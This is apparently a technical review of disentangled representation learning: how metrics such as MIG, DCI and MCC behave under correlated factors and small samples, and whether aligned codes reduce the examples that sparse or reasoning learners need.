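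The agreement between MIG and DCI disentanglement is surprising, because MIG rewards compactness and DCI disentanglement rewards modularity. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), from the same team, separates each score's table from the formula that summarises it. When all the formulas used the same table, MIG, SAP and DCI completeness agreed closely, but they agreed less closely with DCI disentanglement. The original agreement therefore depended partly on how each score fills in its table. It also depended on the models, because the trained VAEs tended either to match numbers and factors one to one or to mix everything, and the two kinds of score give similar results on such codes. IRS, which this study added, agreed poorly with the other scores.

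The choice of score can reverse which of two models ranks higher. In the study, a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I trained on 3DShapes looked about equally well separated when the researchers varied one number at a time and decoded the results, with the DIP-VAE-I slightly better if anything. But the FactorVAE scored higher on MIG (0.66 to 0.33), while the DIP-VAE-I scored higher on DCI disentanglement (0.94 to 0.77).

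*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar conflict between metrics on 3DShapes. Of the six models tested, DIP-VAE-II, a close relative of DIP-VAE-I, had the highest DCI disentanglement (0.867 against 0.805 for β-VAE), while β-VAE had the highest MIG (0.169 against 0.089 for DIP-VAE-II). DIP-VAE-II also had a slightly higher SAP than β-VAE (0.231 against 0.224). If DIP-VAE-II spreads each factor over several numbers without mixing factors, that would explain its higher DCI disentanglement and lower MIG, but not its higher SAP, because SAP also rewards compactness.

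The averages come from only three training runs per model, or two for DIP-VAE-II's DCI score, because inactive code numbers in one run made the calculation return minus infinity. But the conflict seen on 3DShapes also appears on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, where β-VAE had a lower DCI score than an ordinary VAE (0.223 against 0.268) and a higher MIG (0.115 against 0.097).

Scores can disagree even more when some of them test editing directly. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on video, audio and other sequences. The SKD method came second in a test that swaps one factor between two sequences and checks that the others stay the same, but last on the paper's version of DCI disentanglement, with an average of 0.14.

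### Information and separation in the same figure

Locatello and colleagues found that, on the dSprites variants and to some degree on 3DShapes, models with higher scores also tended to do better on the downstream task of predicting the factors from the code. They could not tell whether separation had helped or whether some of the scores were partly measuring informativeness.

MIG's formula mixes separation with informativeness. Suppose an encoder produces the aligned code but gives blue objects the same colour value as objects of the middle colour, and small objects the same size value as medium ones. Each number still holds only one factor, and each factor is still held in only one number. But each number now reveals only 0.92 of the 1.58 bits in its factor, so MIG falls from 1 to 0.58. Ranking models by MIG therefore partly ranks them by informativeness, which later experiments found to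 be the better predictor of task success.

DCI disentanglement has the opposite fault. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) proves that, given enough samples, a code that drops some independent factors and stores the rest perfectly still scores 1 on both disentanglement and completeness. No number in the code helps predict a missing factor, so that factor gets no weight in the average. Only informativeness, the third DCI score, falls, so the other two mean little without it.

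The same formula can also rank models differently depending on the probe used to make the table, as *A Sober Look* found when it compared decision trees, mutual information and linear classifiers. It recommended using the DCI formula with trees or mutual information, and ideally with both.

### What correlated factors do to the scores

In most real data, unlike the standard image sets, the factors are correlated. Suppose that size matches colour in 80% of objects (large red ones, small blue ones and so on) and takes each of the other two values in 10%. The aligned code still stores colour in one number and size in the other, but the size number also carries 0.66 bits of information about colour. The gap shrinks to 0.92 bits and MIG falls to 0.58, the same as for the encoder that lost information.

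Joshi and colleagues tested this kind of failure with codes they built by formula instead of by training, so any error had to come from the score. A perfect code should score 1, but with five or more factors its MIG was about 0.8 when the factors were uncorrelated, and it fell to about 0.2 as their correlation rose to 0.99.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) often errs the other way, giving high scores to codes that mix factors. MCC matches each factor with one number in the code, choosing the pairs with the highest total correlation, and averages their absolute correlations. It is the usual score in research on which codes are provably identifiable. Of the 62 papers Joshi and colleagues found in this area, 25 used MCC and only two used DCI. A code that stores *c* + *s*/2 and *s* + *c*/2 has an MCC of 0.89 if colour and size are independent, and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although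 the mixing is the same. In the stress tests, MCC reached 0.97 for mixed codes.

Correlation between the factors can also lower MCC. In the rotated code, MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.60 over the same range of correlations, because the second number is a difference between colour and size, which gives little information about either factor once they nearly coincide. Comparing MCC values between data sets with different correlations is therefore unsafe.

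### Repairs for correlated factors

One remedy is to change the definitions, as *Defining and Measuring Disentanglement for non-Independent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar, Ortega and colleagues, 2024) does. It calls a number modular if, once the number's own factor is known, the other factors provide no further information about the number. A number is compact for a factor if, once the number is known, the rest of the code adds no information about the factor. In the example with 80% matching, the size number carries information about colour, but only through size, so it still counts as modular.

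The modularity score compares two models, one that predicts a number in the code from its own factor and one that predicts it from all the factors. If the two predictions agree, the number is modular. Dividing the difference between the predictions by the error of a model that tries to predict random noise keeps the score between 0 and 1. The compactness score compares predictions of a factor from one number in the code with predictions from the whole code.

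One test of the scores used a code made up of the cosines of three angles and one number of pure noise. The third angle was either independent of the other two or equal to their average. The code was the same function of the angles in both cases, so a sound score should not change.

| Score | Independent angles | Third angle is the average of the others |
|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement | 0.99 | 0.10 |
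| DCI completeness | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| MIG | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| SAP | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| New modularity score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New compactness score | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The FactorVAE score also stayed at 1.00, but this is not evidence that the factors were separated. When Almudévar and colleagues tested a code that mixed the angles in pairs, the FactorVAE score rose from 0.31 with independent angles to 1.00 with dependent ones. The new modularity score also rose, from 0.35 to 0.80. Part of that rise is justified, because the average of the first two angles is a factor in the dependent case, and one number in the mixed code held that average.

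A second experiment used handwritten digits from 0 to 3, in which the colours of the digit and the background depended partly on which digit it was. A VAE was trained with labels to put each factor in its own number. A linear classifier given only the corresponding number identified the digit 99.25% of the time and both colours every time. Changing the three numbers separately produced every combination of digit and colours. But existing compactness scores were far from their maximum, while the new one was close to it. This is better evidence than the cosines because it shows that a code can be usable for reading out and editing factors even when it scores poorly on a standard measure.

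For correlated factors, Joshi and colleagues instead recommend the R² of a probe trained on the whole code, which hardly changed with the correlation between factors in their tests. But R² avoids the distortion because it measures informativeness rather than alignment, and it gives the aligned and rotated codes the same score of 1. T-MEX, a score based on tests of conditional independence, does measure alignment and stayed close to 1 for the perfect code at every correlation. However, it failed their tests with missing factors and with codes that have more numbers than factors, and it could not be computed from very small samples.

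### Small samples and long codes

When *A Sober Look* computed each score twice, the two rankings of models were much the same with 10,000 labelled images but agreed much less with 100. The FactorVAE and IRS scores were the most stable with 100 images, followed by DCI disentanglement and MIG. In stress tests by Joshi and colleagues, DCI and R² needed about 500 samples to settle, and MIG gave no result with 50.

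A useless code can also score well when the sample is small. Joshi and colleagues generated codes from random noise and found an MCC of 0.83 when each code had half as many numbers as there were samples. With few samples, some of the numbers correlate with the factors by chance, and MCC is calculated from the highest correlations. The researchers recommend publishing the score of a random code of the same length beside every result.

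They also warn against MCC when a code has more than a tenth as many numbers as there are samples, such as a language model's 4,096 numbers with a few hundred samples. Their formula gives less cause for concern. It puts the average chance score of a long code at roughly √(2 log *m* / *n*) or more, for *m* numbers and *n* samples. For 4,096 numbers and 500 samples, that lower bound is about 0.18. The 0.83 came from a much shorter code with very few samples.

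DCI scores can also rise simply because a code is longer. Joshi and colleagues mixed all the factors linearly into codes of increasing length. DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 for codes with 1.5 times as many numbers as factors to about 0.80 for codes with ten times as many, although every number still mixed several factors. A high DCI score is therefore weak evidence of separation in the very long codes that people use to interpret language models.

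### The need for known factors

All these scores compare the code with factors that somebody has already listed and labelled. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores also require the tester to find or generate images that share one factor value and differ in the rest, which is usually impossible with photographs.

Even with perfect labels, the list of factors may be a matter of choice. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a resistor in an electric circuit, described by its temperature, resistance, current and voltage. The resistance depends on the temperature, and the voltage is the current times the resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. A code that stores temperature and current therefore contains all the information about the four, but none of the scores they tested could reliably distinguish it from a code that had lost information. R² and DCI correctly treated a missing factor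 as redundant when it depended on one other factor, but no score did so when it depended on two, as voltage does. Whether two factors or four is the right description depends on what people want to do with it, so it cannot be determined from the code alone.

Barami and colleagues try to avoid labelling data by hand. They show pairs of samples to a vision-language model, an AI system that takes images and text, and ask it to describe the differences. Another language model groups the answers into factors, and the vision-language model then labels every sample. On 100 clips of talking faces, its labels matched those of human annotators every time for sex, 92% of the time for background and 63% for shirt colour. On two artificial data sets with known factors, ranking the methods with the automatic labels gave almost the same order as with the true labels.

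This makes it possible to compute scores on real video, although the one method that Barami and colleagues trained on those clips produced blurry faces and did not separate the factors well. It also ties the scores more closely to language, because the system can find only differences that it has words for. A code that stored a real but unnamed factor in a single number would get no credit for it. Matching named factors also doesn't measure what people can read in a code, which requires tests with human users.

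## Why separated factors could reduce the examples needed

An alignment score describes only how a representation is laid out. Whether that layout reduces the number of labelled examples needed also depends on the small model that learns from the representation.

### Rules that use few numbers

Suppose a frozen code has *k* numbers and the correct rule for a downstream task is sparse, meaning it uses only *s* of them. (From here on, *s* is this count, not an object's size.) A learner that looks for sparse rules has to find out which numbers matter and what weight each should have. With *k* = 100 and *s* = 2, there are 4,950 possible pairs. A yes-or-no label can at best halve the list of candidates, so the learner needs at least 13 labels to be sure of the right pair. In general, the number of halvings grows on the order of *s*·log(*k*/*s*), and fitting the weights adds a term of order *s*.

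A learner that doesn't assume sparsity has to fit all *k* weights, so it needs on the order of *k* examples. In a linear rule, each example supplies one equation, so if *k* is 100, 60 examples leave the weights free to vary in 40 directions.

For *k* = 100 and *s* = 2, *s*·log(*k*/*s*) is 2 × ln 50, or about 8, compared with 100 for the learner that fits everything. Both figures ignore constants, and eight examples would rarely be enough in practice. Using base 2 for the logarithm raises the 8 to about 11, and noisy labels or a stricter accuracy target raise both requirements. The comparison is more useful for showing how the requirements grow. If the code doubles to 200 numbers, the first figure rises from about 8 to 9 and the second from 100 to 200.

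Trying every subset soon becomes impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 numbers from 100. The usual shortcut is an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training error and pushes many weights to exactly zero. Linear regression with this penalty is called the lasso. *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over ℓ<sub>q</sub>-balls* (2009) showed that, for sparse linear rules and noisy labels, the best guaranteed error is on the order of *s*·log *k* divided by the number of examples. L1 methods match this up to a constant, although they need slightly stronger conditions on the inputs.

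### Learners that ignore the axes

The argument so far assumes that the relevant factors sit in separate numbers and that the learner looks for them there. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) showed how much the second assumption matters. A learner is rotation-invariant if its predictions stay the same when the same rotation is applied to all its training inputs and the test input. Such a learner therefore does equally well on the aligned code and the rotated code.

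Many common learners are of this kind, including logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) with an L2 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. If the inputs rotate, the weights can rotate with them without changing the predictions or the sum of squares. The sum of absolute values does change. For example, a rule that puts a weight of 1 on one of 100 inputs and 0 on the rest will, after a random rotation, have about a hundred small weights with an average size of 0.08. Their squares still add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to about 8, so an L1 penalty on the correct rule is now about eight times as large.

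According to Ng, the perceptron, support vector machines with most kernels, and neural networks trained by backpropagation are also rotation-invariant, provided the networks' initial weights favour no direction. Learners that depend on the axes include L1-penalised logistic regression, naive Bayes, and decision trees that split on one feature at a time.

Ng proved that the number of examples L1-penalised logistic regression needs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs. Ng also proved that for any rotation-invariant learner, some problem with *k* inputs, only one of them relevant, takes at least on the order of *k*/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε. The proof starts from an older result that some problem with a flat boundary between two classes in *k* dimensions needs this many examples. Ng rotates that problem's inputs until the boundary is perpendicular to the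 first axis, so that the label depends only on the first input. A rotation-invariant learner makes the same predictions as before the rotation, so it needs just as many examples.

In Ng's simulations, each learner had 100 training examples and up to 1,000 inputs, only one of which was relevant. The error of L1-penalised logistic regression stayed low throughout. With an L2 penalty, the error rapidly approached 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

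Ng's result concerns the worst case, and related bounds do not apply once there are as many examples as inputs. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to larger samples with noisy labels. In its setting, the target equals one input plus noise of variance σ², and each of *k* perpendicular examples is repeated *m* times. The squared error of a rotation-invariant learner is then at least (*k* − 1)/*k* × σ²/(σ² + *m*). For *k* = 100, σ² = 1 and *m* = 10 (1,000 examples), this lower bound is 0.09. A learner that favours sparse rules can reach an error on the order of σ²·log *k*/(*mk*), or about 0.005 with constants ignored.

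The gap appears even without noise added to the labels. In *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied yes-or-no labels drawn at random from the correct probabilities. A learner given the probabilities themselves can recover the rule exactly from more examples than there are inputs, whichever way the axes point. Given only the yes-or-no labels, a rotation-invariant learner has an excess error of at least order (*k* − 1)/*n* for *n* examples, while a simple learner that favours sparse rules has one of order *s*·log *k*/*n*. Alignment should therefore help most when labels are few or noisy.

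The second learner in that comparison replaces each weight with the product of two parameters and trains both by gradient descent. Each weight then changes at a rate proportional to its current size, so useful weights grow quickly while the others stay near zero, provided that training stops early. Warmuth and colleagues used the same technique in a network that classifies small pictures of clothing. It scored 85%, the same as an ordinary network. When they doubled the number of inputs by adding random pixels, the modified network's score stayed the same, but the ordinary network's fell to 71%.

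Sensitivity to the axes does not guarantee that a training method needs fewer examples. Warmuth and colleagues found that Adagrad and Adam, two widely used methods that set a separate step size for each weight, tend to avoid sparse solutions and learn the noise before the signal. Training a classifier with Adam on a well-aligned representation may therefore lose part of the possible saving in examples.

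Sample efficiency depends on both the code and the learner. Like the lasso, people who read a code one number at a time look along its axes, so rotating the code hides what they are looking for. Sample efficiency and interpretability can therefore both depend on the choice of axes, but the axes that suit a task need not be the ones a reader would recognise.

### The cost of an unknown rotation

A learner that knew the rotation could undo it and search for a sparse rule with as few examples as before. It needs the extra examples because it doesn't know the rotation. A rotation of two numbers is described by one angle, but a rotation of 100 numbers involves 4,950, one for each pair of axes.

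A learner can sometimes work out the rotation from the inputs without labels. Warmuth and colleagues point out that an algorithm that knows the covariances of the original inputs, and therefore how unevenly they spread in different directions, can compute an unknown rotation from the rotated inputs and undo it. Ng's list of rotation-invariant learners includes any method that first runs independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for axes along which the data look independent. If the factors are independent and do not follow bell curves, ICA finds the same axes in the aligned and the rotated code, and a lasso trained on its output should need few examples in both cases. Rotation invariance therefore raises the number of examples needed only when the inputs give no clue to the axes. The lower bounds for larger samples assume such inputs, whose distribution is the same in every direction.

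Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fingerprints for Medical Time Series with Redundancy-Constrained Information Maximization*, apply the argument to learned codes. By their proposition, learning a diagnosis that depends on *s* of *k* factors takes on the order of *k* examples from a randomly rotated code and at most on the order of *s*·log *k* from an aligned one. Their encoder compresses recordings such as electrocardiograms into *k* vectors, with a penalty that pushes the vectors to be perpendicular to one another. But mixing the vectors by a rotation does not change the penalty, so the penalty alone cannot produce the alignment that the proposition assumes.

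### When the saving shrinks

The saving shrinks as the task uses more of the factors. If the rule uses 50 of 100 numbers, finding them takes about 50 × ln 2, or 35, examples and fitting their weights takes about 50 more, so the total is only slightly below 100. The saving is also limited when the code is short. If two numbers are relevant in a code of ten, a typical length for the VAEs described earlier, the estimate is 3 examples against 10, and the ignored constants could easily cancel that difference.

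The factors must also match the task. If a price depends on the sum of colour and size, a sparse learner will do better on a rotated code, with one coordinate for that sum, than on a code that separates colour and size.

Studies of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, also find that the benefit depends on how well the assumed structure fits the problem, although there it comes from splitting the problem into parts rather than from sparse rules. If a system consists of three independent parts with ten situations each, an agent that ignores the structure faces 1,000 combinations. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the number of samples needed can instead grow with the sum of the parts' sizes (30 in this example), or in favourable cases with the size of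 the largest part (10). When the parts are only roughly independent, treating them as separate still reduces the number of samples needed but makes the solution less accurate.

Wu and Li (2026), in *Factorized Spectral Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, encode an agent's state and action separately, then multiply the two codes element by element. If the environment has this product form, the number of samples proven sufficient is smaller than for a joint encoder, though this does not prove that the joint encoder needs more. If the environment has the form only approximately, the separate codes introduce a bias. In simulated control experiments, the separate encoders earned the highest average reward on all five tasks with at least 21 action dimensions.

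Finally, the comparison between aligned and rotated codes assumes that both hold the same information. β-VAE and its relatives can violate this assumption by dropping fine details. If an encoder drops the small bruises on a fruit, a classifier trained on its codes cannot separate bruised fruit from unbruised fruit, however many labelled examples it has.

### Sparse learners on aligned and mixed codes

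In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) call a code disentangled if it equals the true factors apart from their order and scale. They compare disentangled codes with codes that are invertible linear mixtures of the factors, including rotations and mixtures that stretch some directions.

They first show that a linear predictor fitted by maximum likelihood, with no penalty, makes the same predictions from the mixed code as from the disentangled one. This holds for any number of examples, as long as the best fit is unique.

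Whether a code is disentangled or mixed matters once the predictor may use only as many of the code's numbers as the task has relevant factors. For both codes, this limit lowers the estimation error, which comes from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. The correct rule stays within the limit if the code is disentangled. On a mixed code it usually needs more numbers than the limit allows, so the learner has to use a worse rule, and no amount of data removes the resulting approximation error.

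To test this, Lachapelle and colleagues simulated 100 factors, with strong correlations between neighbours, and generated labels that depended on 5%, 20% or 80% of them. They made the entangled code by multiplying the factors by a random rotation. They then trained a lasso and a ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty) on both the original factors and the entangled code, using between 25 and 150 examples, and chose the strength of each penalty by cross-validation on the training data.

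In the sparsest case, the lasso on the disentangled code explained more than half of the variance in new labels after 25 examples, while the other three combinations of method and code explained almost none. The lasso reached its best performance with 50 examples on the disentangled code but needed 150 on the rotated code. Ridge regression did equally well on both codes, as the theory requires. The advantage of the disentangled code shrank as more factors became relevant, and with enough examples all four combinations performed similarly.

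This is the rotation test proposed at the start, applied to learning alone, and it shows that alignment caused the saving. The threefold saving is smaller than the formula's ratio of about 7 for five relevant numbers out of 100, which is unsurprising because the formula ignores constants. The simulation met every premise of the argument, because the factors were known exactly and the rule was linear.

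### Sparse tasks as a source of alignment

The second part of the paper reverses the argument. If sparse predictors work only on codes with the right axes, then many sparse tasks should together reveal those axes. Suppose some tasks depend only on colour and others only on size. An encoder trained so that each task uses as few numbers as possible will then learn the aligned code, where each task needs one number instead of two.

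Lachapelle and colleagues proved a general version. Under their conditions, an encoder must be disentangled if it allows a perfect fit on every task with predictors that use no more of its output numbers than the task has relevant factors. The factors may be correlated, and the encoder need not preserve everything in the image. The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of tasks and requires them to vary in two ways.

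The first condition is that, for every factor, the tasks that do not use it must together use all the other factors. If colour and size were always relevant to the same tasks, those tasks could not be used to distinguish them. With six factors, each relevant to a task with probability one half, the chance of violating this condition is below 10% for 20 tasks and about 0.03% for 40, according to the paper's formula.

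The second condition is that tasks using the same factors must weight them differently. Lachapelle and colleagues give a counterexample with three factors and three tasks, each of which adds a different pair of factors with equal weights. They construct a code that mixes the factors, yet every task still needs only two numbers, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer the true factors. The tasks thus determine which axes sparsity favours. If every task depended on either the sum or the difference of colour and size, the sparsest code would represent that sum and difference instead of colour and size themselves.

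Training with a count of the numbers each predictor uses is intractable, so Lachapelle and colleagues replaced the count with an L1-type penalty. They trained an encoder on 3DShapes with a stream of artificial tasks. Each task had 50 labelled images, and its label was a random weighted sum of a random subset of the six factors, plus noise. For comparison, they trained a second encoder with an L2 penalty and also applied ICA to that encoder's output.

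When the factors were independent, the encoder trained with the L1 penalty reached a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.99, against 0.63 for an encoder trained without a penalty. When the factors had a correlation of 0.9, the L1 version scored 0.96 and the L2 version 0.79. MCC tends to overstate how well mixed codes separate correlated factors, but this would have raised the L2 version's score too. ICA did much worse when the factors were strongly correlated because it assumes they are independent. The factors could be recovered linearly from almost all the encoders' representations, so the encoders differed mainly in how well their axes matched individual factors.

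The method tolerated some violations of the theorem's conditions. When the factors were relevant only in fixed pairs, MCC remained fairly high. When every task used all six factors, the L1 version did poorly and fell behind the L2 version. But the L1 version worked about as well as before when every factor had some weight in every task and many weights were small. These scores come from the best penalty strength, however, and finding that strength requires knowing the true factors. Lachapelle and colleagues note that accuracy on new data cannot identify it, because a code that mixes the factors can predict just as well.

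They also tried sparse predictors on miniImageNet, a set of photographs used to test learning from few examples. Each task had five classes with five images per class, and the code had about 16,000 numbers. The sparse predictors matched the accuracy of dense ones at a sparsity of around 30% and lost accuracy as the penalty grew stronger. On these photographs, sparsity therefore reduced how much of the code each task used, but not the number of examples needed for a given accuracy. Because the true factors of the photographs are unknown, the experiment could not show whether the code had become more disentangled.

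## Experiments on learning from fewer examples

In the simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues, alignment reduced the number of examples a lasso needed from 150 to 50. The lasso had the true factors, a linear rule to learn, and a penalty suited to learning it. None of these conditions is guaranteed with an encoder trained on images, so only experiments on learned representations can show whether the reduction carries over.

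### Recovering one factor at a time

Locatello and colleagues used a very simple downstream task, predicting the value of each factor from the code. They trained two kinds of classifier on the codes of each of their VAEs: logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The training sets contained 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labelled images, and the test set contained another 10,000. They defined statistical efficiency as the average accuracy over the factors after training on 100 images, divided by the average accuracy after training on 10,000. A classifier that is right 80% of the time after 100 images and 100% of the time after 10,000 has a statistical efficiency of 0.8.

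If separation saved examples, VAEs with higher disentanglement scores should have had higher ratios. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable relation of this kind.

The ratio is a questionable measure, however. A code that has lost most of the information about the factors might allow 30% accuracy with 100 images and 32% with 10,000. Its ratio would be 0.94, although it would be less useful than the code with a ratio of 0.8. In the experiments, some AnnealedVAEs had high ratios on the noisy version of dSprites and the version with *The Scream* in the background because their accuracy was low at both sample sizes. The ratio also does not show how many examples a classifier needs to reach a given accuracy.

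*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* reports one exception to the negative result. On 3DShapes, and to some extent on a set of car images, VAEs with higher DCI disentanglement and MIG had higher ratios when the classifier was a set of boosted trees. On 3DShapes, the more disentangled models also tended to be more accurate with 100 images. This fits the theory of sparse learners, because trees depend on the axes, while logistic regression with an L2 penalty, the default in the team's software library, does not. But the codes had only ten numbers, so the theory predicts a small saving even for trees. The more disentangled models may also have held more information about the factors.

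Researchers still use the ratio. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports that boosted trees trained on its codes for 100 images from 3DShapes kept 89.0% of the accuracy they had with 10,000, compared with 86.3% for a rival method, DyGA. The gap is small, and the two methods may differ in much more than alignment. The ratio alone also does not show which method's codes gave the more accurate classifier.

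### Puzzles that require comparing images

Naming one factor at a time may be too easy a task to show a benefit. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, Van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) used puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing, and the solver picks the missing image from six candidates. One, two or three factors stay constant along every row. For example, the objects might all be red in the top row, blue in the middle row and green in the bottom row, while their sizes and positions vary. The solver must work out from the complete rows which factors stay constant, then pick the candidate that keeps them constant in the last row.

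Aligned codes could help here. If two images show objects of the same colour but different sizes, their aligned codes share one number. In the rotated code both numbers differ, and only their sum stays the same. A network that compares images using the rotated code therefore has to learn to compute that sum before it can detect that the colour is constant.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues made puzzles from 3DShapes and from a version of dSprites with coloured objects, grey backgrounds and no rotation. For each image set they trained six kinds of VAE with six penalty strengths and five random seeds, giving 360 encoders in all, each with a ten-number code. They froze the encoders and trained ten reasoning networks on the codes from each, 3,600 in total. Each reasoning network, a Wild Relation Network (WReN), takes the codes of the eight given images and one candidate answer, passes every pair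 of codes through a small network, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score. Its answer is the candidate with the highest score.

Training lasted 100,000 steps, each with 32 new puzzles. Up to about step 20,000, reasoning networks were more accurate when their encoders had higher disentanglement scores. For both image sets, this correlation was strong for the FactorVAE and BetaVAE scores, slightly weaker for DCI disentanglement, and fairly weak for MIG and SAP. The FactorVAE score also predicted early accuracy much better than the VAE's reconstruction error did. By step 100,000, the disentanglement scores no longer correlated strongly with accuracy, and reconstruction error had become the better predictor. Van Steenkiste and colleagues concluded that disentangled codes make learning more sample-efficient, and that a network with enough examples can overcome the difficulty of an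 entangled code.

The "few" examples in this experiment numbered 32,000 puzzles at the earliest measurement, after 1,000 steps of 32 puzzles each, and 640,000 after 20,000 steps. A sparse learner could save only a handful of examples on a ten-number code, so the theory of sparse learning can hardly explain the advantage. Because every step used new puzzles, the experiment also can't be used to tell whether a network needs fewer examples or fewer training steps. Separating the two would require training on a fixed, small set of puzzles until accuracy stopped improving, which van Steenkiste and colleagues deliberately avoided because it brings in overfitting.

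They also needed to rule out that the better-separated codes simply held more information. They argued that the VAEs mostly reconstructed the images well, so any difference in accuracy should come from how the codes stored the information. But reconstruction error is measured pixel by pixel, and confusing a small ellipse with a small heart changes few pixels but may still make a puzzle about shape unsolvable. The decoder is also a deep network, so it can rebuild an image from a tangled code that a simpler network could not easily use. They acknowledged that some of the disentanglement scores might partly measure how easily a simple model can read the factors.

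### Informativeness as the explanation

Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, investigated this doubt using the same kinds of puzzle. They trained 360 VAEs of the earlier types and 360 encoders with BYOL, a general-purpose method that does not aim to separate factors. BYOL makes two altered versions of an image, for instance by changing its colours and blurring it, and trains a network to predict the code of one version from the other. It has no decoder, and its objective does not reward independence between the numbers in the code. For each of the 720 encoders, Nai and colleagues trained five WReNs and five Transformers (the type of network behind current language models). This made 7,200 reasoning networks, each trained for 10,000 steps, or 320,000 puzzles.

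The table gives the best result for each type of encoder, averaged over the five reasoning networks. It also gives the MED score of the winning encoder. MED is a version of DCI disentanglement that uses mutual information instead of a trained probe, which makes it easier to compare codes of different lengths.

| Images | Reasoning network | Best VAE: accuracy (MED) | Best BYOL: accuracy (MED) |
|---|---|---|---|
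| 3DShapes | WReN | 84.8% (0.60) | 87.1% (0.13) |
| 3DShapes | Transformer | 87.0% (0.68) | 88.0% (0.12) |
| dSprites variant | WReN | 68.7% (0.29) | 72.2% (0.13) |
| dSprites variant | Transformer | 66.4% (0.29) | 78.1% (0.13) |

BYOL had higher accuracy in every comparison despite its much lower MED scores. Its lead on 3DShapes is small relative to the spread between the five networks, whose standard deviation reached 6 points in one case, so those results are safer to treat as equal. The networks trained on BYOL codes did not learn more slowly either. With WReNs on 3DShapes, BYOL led at first, the VAEs caught up, and BYOL finished higher. With Transformers, BYOL's accuracy rose faster, but BYOL and the VAEs ended close together. SimSiam, another general-purpose method, reached 85.1% with WReNs on 3DShapes.

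Nai and colleagues then looked for a property that predicted puzzle accuracy better than separation did. They measured informativeness by training a logistic regression on 10,000 labelled codes to predict each factor, then averaging its accuracy across factors. On 3DShapes, this measure correlated with puzzle accuracy more strongly than any disentanglement score, at every training step they examined and with both types of encoder. The FactorVAE score and DCI disentanglement also correlated strongly with puzzle accuracy among the VAEs, but the correlations with disentanglement scores were weak or negative among the BYOL encoders.

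Van Steenkiste and colleagues had also tried logistic regression, but they trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each value of a factor. Nai and colleagues trained one classifier to choose among all the values, which gave higher accuracy and a stronger correlation with success on the puzzles. They also tried a small neural network as the probe, but it was powerful enough to get similar scores on different codes, so its scores predicted little.

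That failed probe helps clarify what "informativeness" means in this study. If a neural network could recover the factors about equally well from most of the VAE codes, the codes differed more in how easily a linear model could recover the factors than in how much information they contained. The useful property would then be the linear decodability of the factors, which does not depend on the choice of axes.

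To separate informativeness from alignment, Nai and colleagues found the five encoders closest to each encoder in logistic regression accuracy and subtracted their average disentanglement score from its own. The difference measures how disentangled a code is relative to codes that are about equally informative. For example, an encoder with a FactorVAE score of 0.85 whose five neighbours average 0.80 has an adjusted score of 0.05. If alignment matters by itself, this encoder should do better on the puzzles than its neighbours.

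For VAEs with WReNs on 3DShapes, the adjusted scores correlated only mildly with puzzle accuracy. Better-separated codes kept only a small advantage, during the first 2,000 steps (64,000 puzzles).

Among the VAEs, the FactorVAE and BetaVAE scores, which van Steenkiste and colleagues found most predictive in 2019, correlated strongly with logistic regression accuracy, a measure of informativeness. Other disentanglement scores correlated with it only mildly. The FactorVAE score also falls when an encoder drops a factor, as the colour-only code showed. A VAE that has lost the shape of the object therefore scores worse and solves fewer puzzles about shape, so the 2019 result could arise even if alignment has no effect on reasoning.

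The same pattern appeared in a test of fairness, which measured how much a prediction of one factor changes with another factor that should be irrelevant. Across the VAEs on 3DShapes, unfairness had a rank correlation of −0.96 with logistic regression accuracy, −0.60 with the FactorVAE score and −0.03 with MIG.

### What the matched comparison leaves open

Nai and colleagues' title is about whether disentanglement is necessary, and they have good evidence on that point. Codes with low MED scores supported fast learning on these puzzles, so high alignment was not needed. It is harder to conclude that alignment has no effect.

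The VAE codes had ten numbers, while the BYOL codes had between 32 and 256. A longer code gives a linear classifier more directions to use and the reasoning network more inputs, either of which could make up for poor alignment. The two types of encoder differed in code length and training method as well as alignment.

The evidence that BYOL codes are badly separated is also weaker than it appears from the table. On 3DShapes, BYOL averaged lower than the VAEs on MIG (0.08 against 0.26) and MED (0.24 against 0.45), but higher on the FactorVAE score (0.96 against 0.82) and the BetaVAE score (nearly 1.00 against 0.94). One explanation is that BYOL spreads a factor over many numbers, some of which mostly respond to that factor. Another is that a long code makes it easier to get a high FactorVAE score, because the tester picks the single steadiest number and has more to choose from.

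Matching within the VAEs avoids the difference in length, but it still compares separately trained models. Matching on linear access could also hide part of the effect of training for separation. If that training helps with the puzzles by making the factors easier to read out linearly, comparing only codes with equal linear access would leave out that benefit. The benefit would matter to an engineer deciding whether to use a FactorVAE, but it would not come from alignment itself, because a rotated copy of the same code would keep it.

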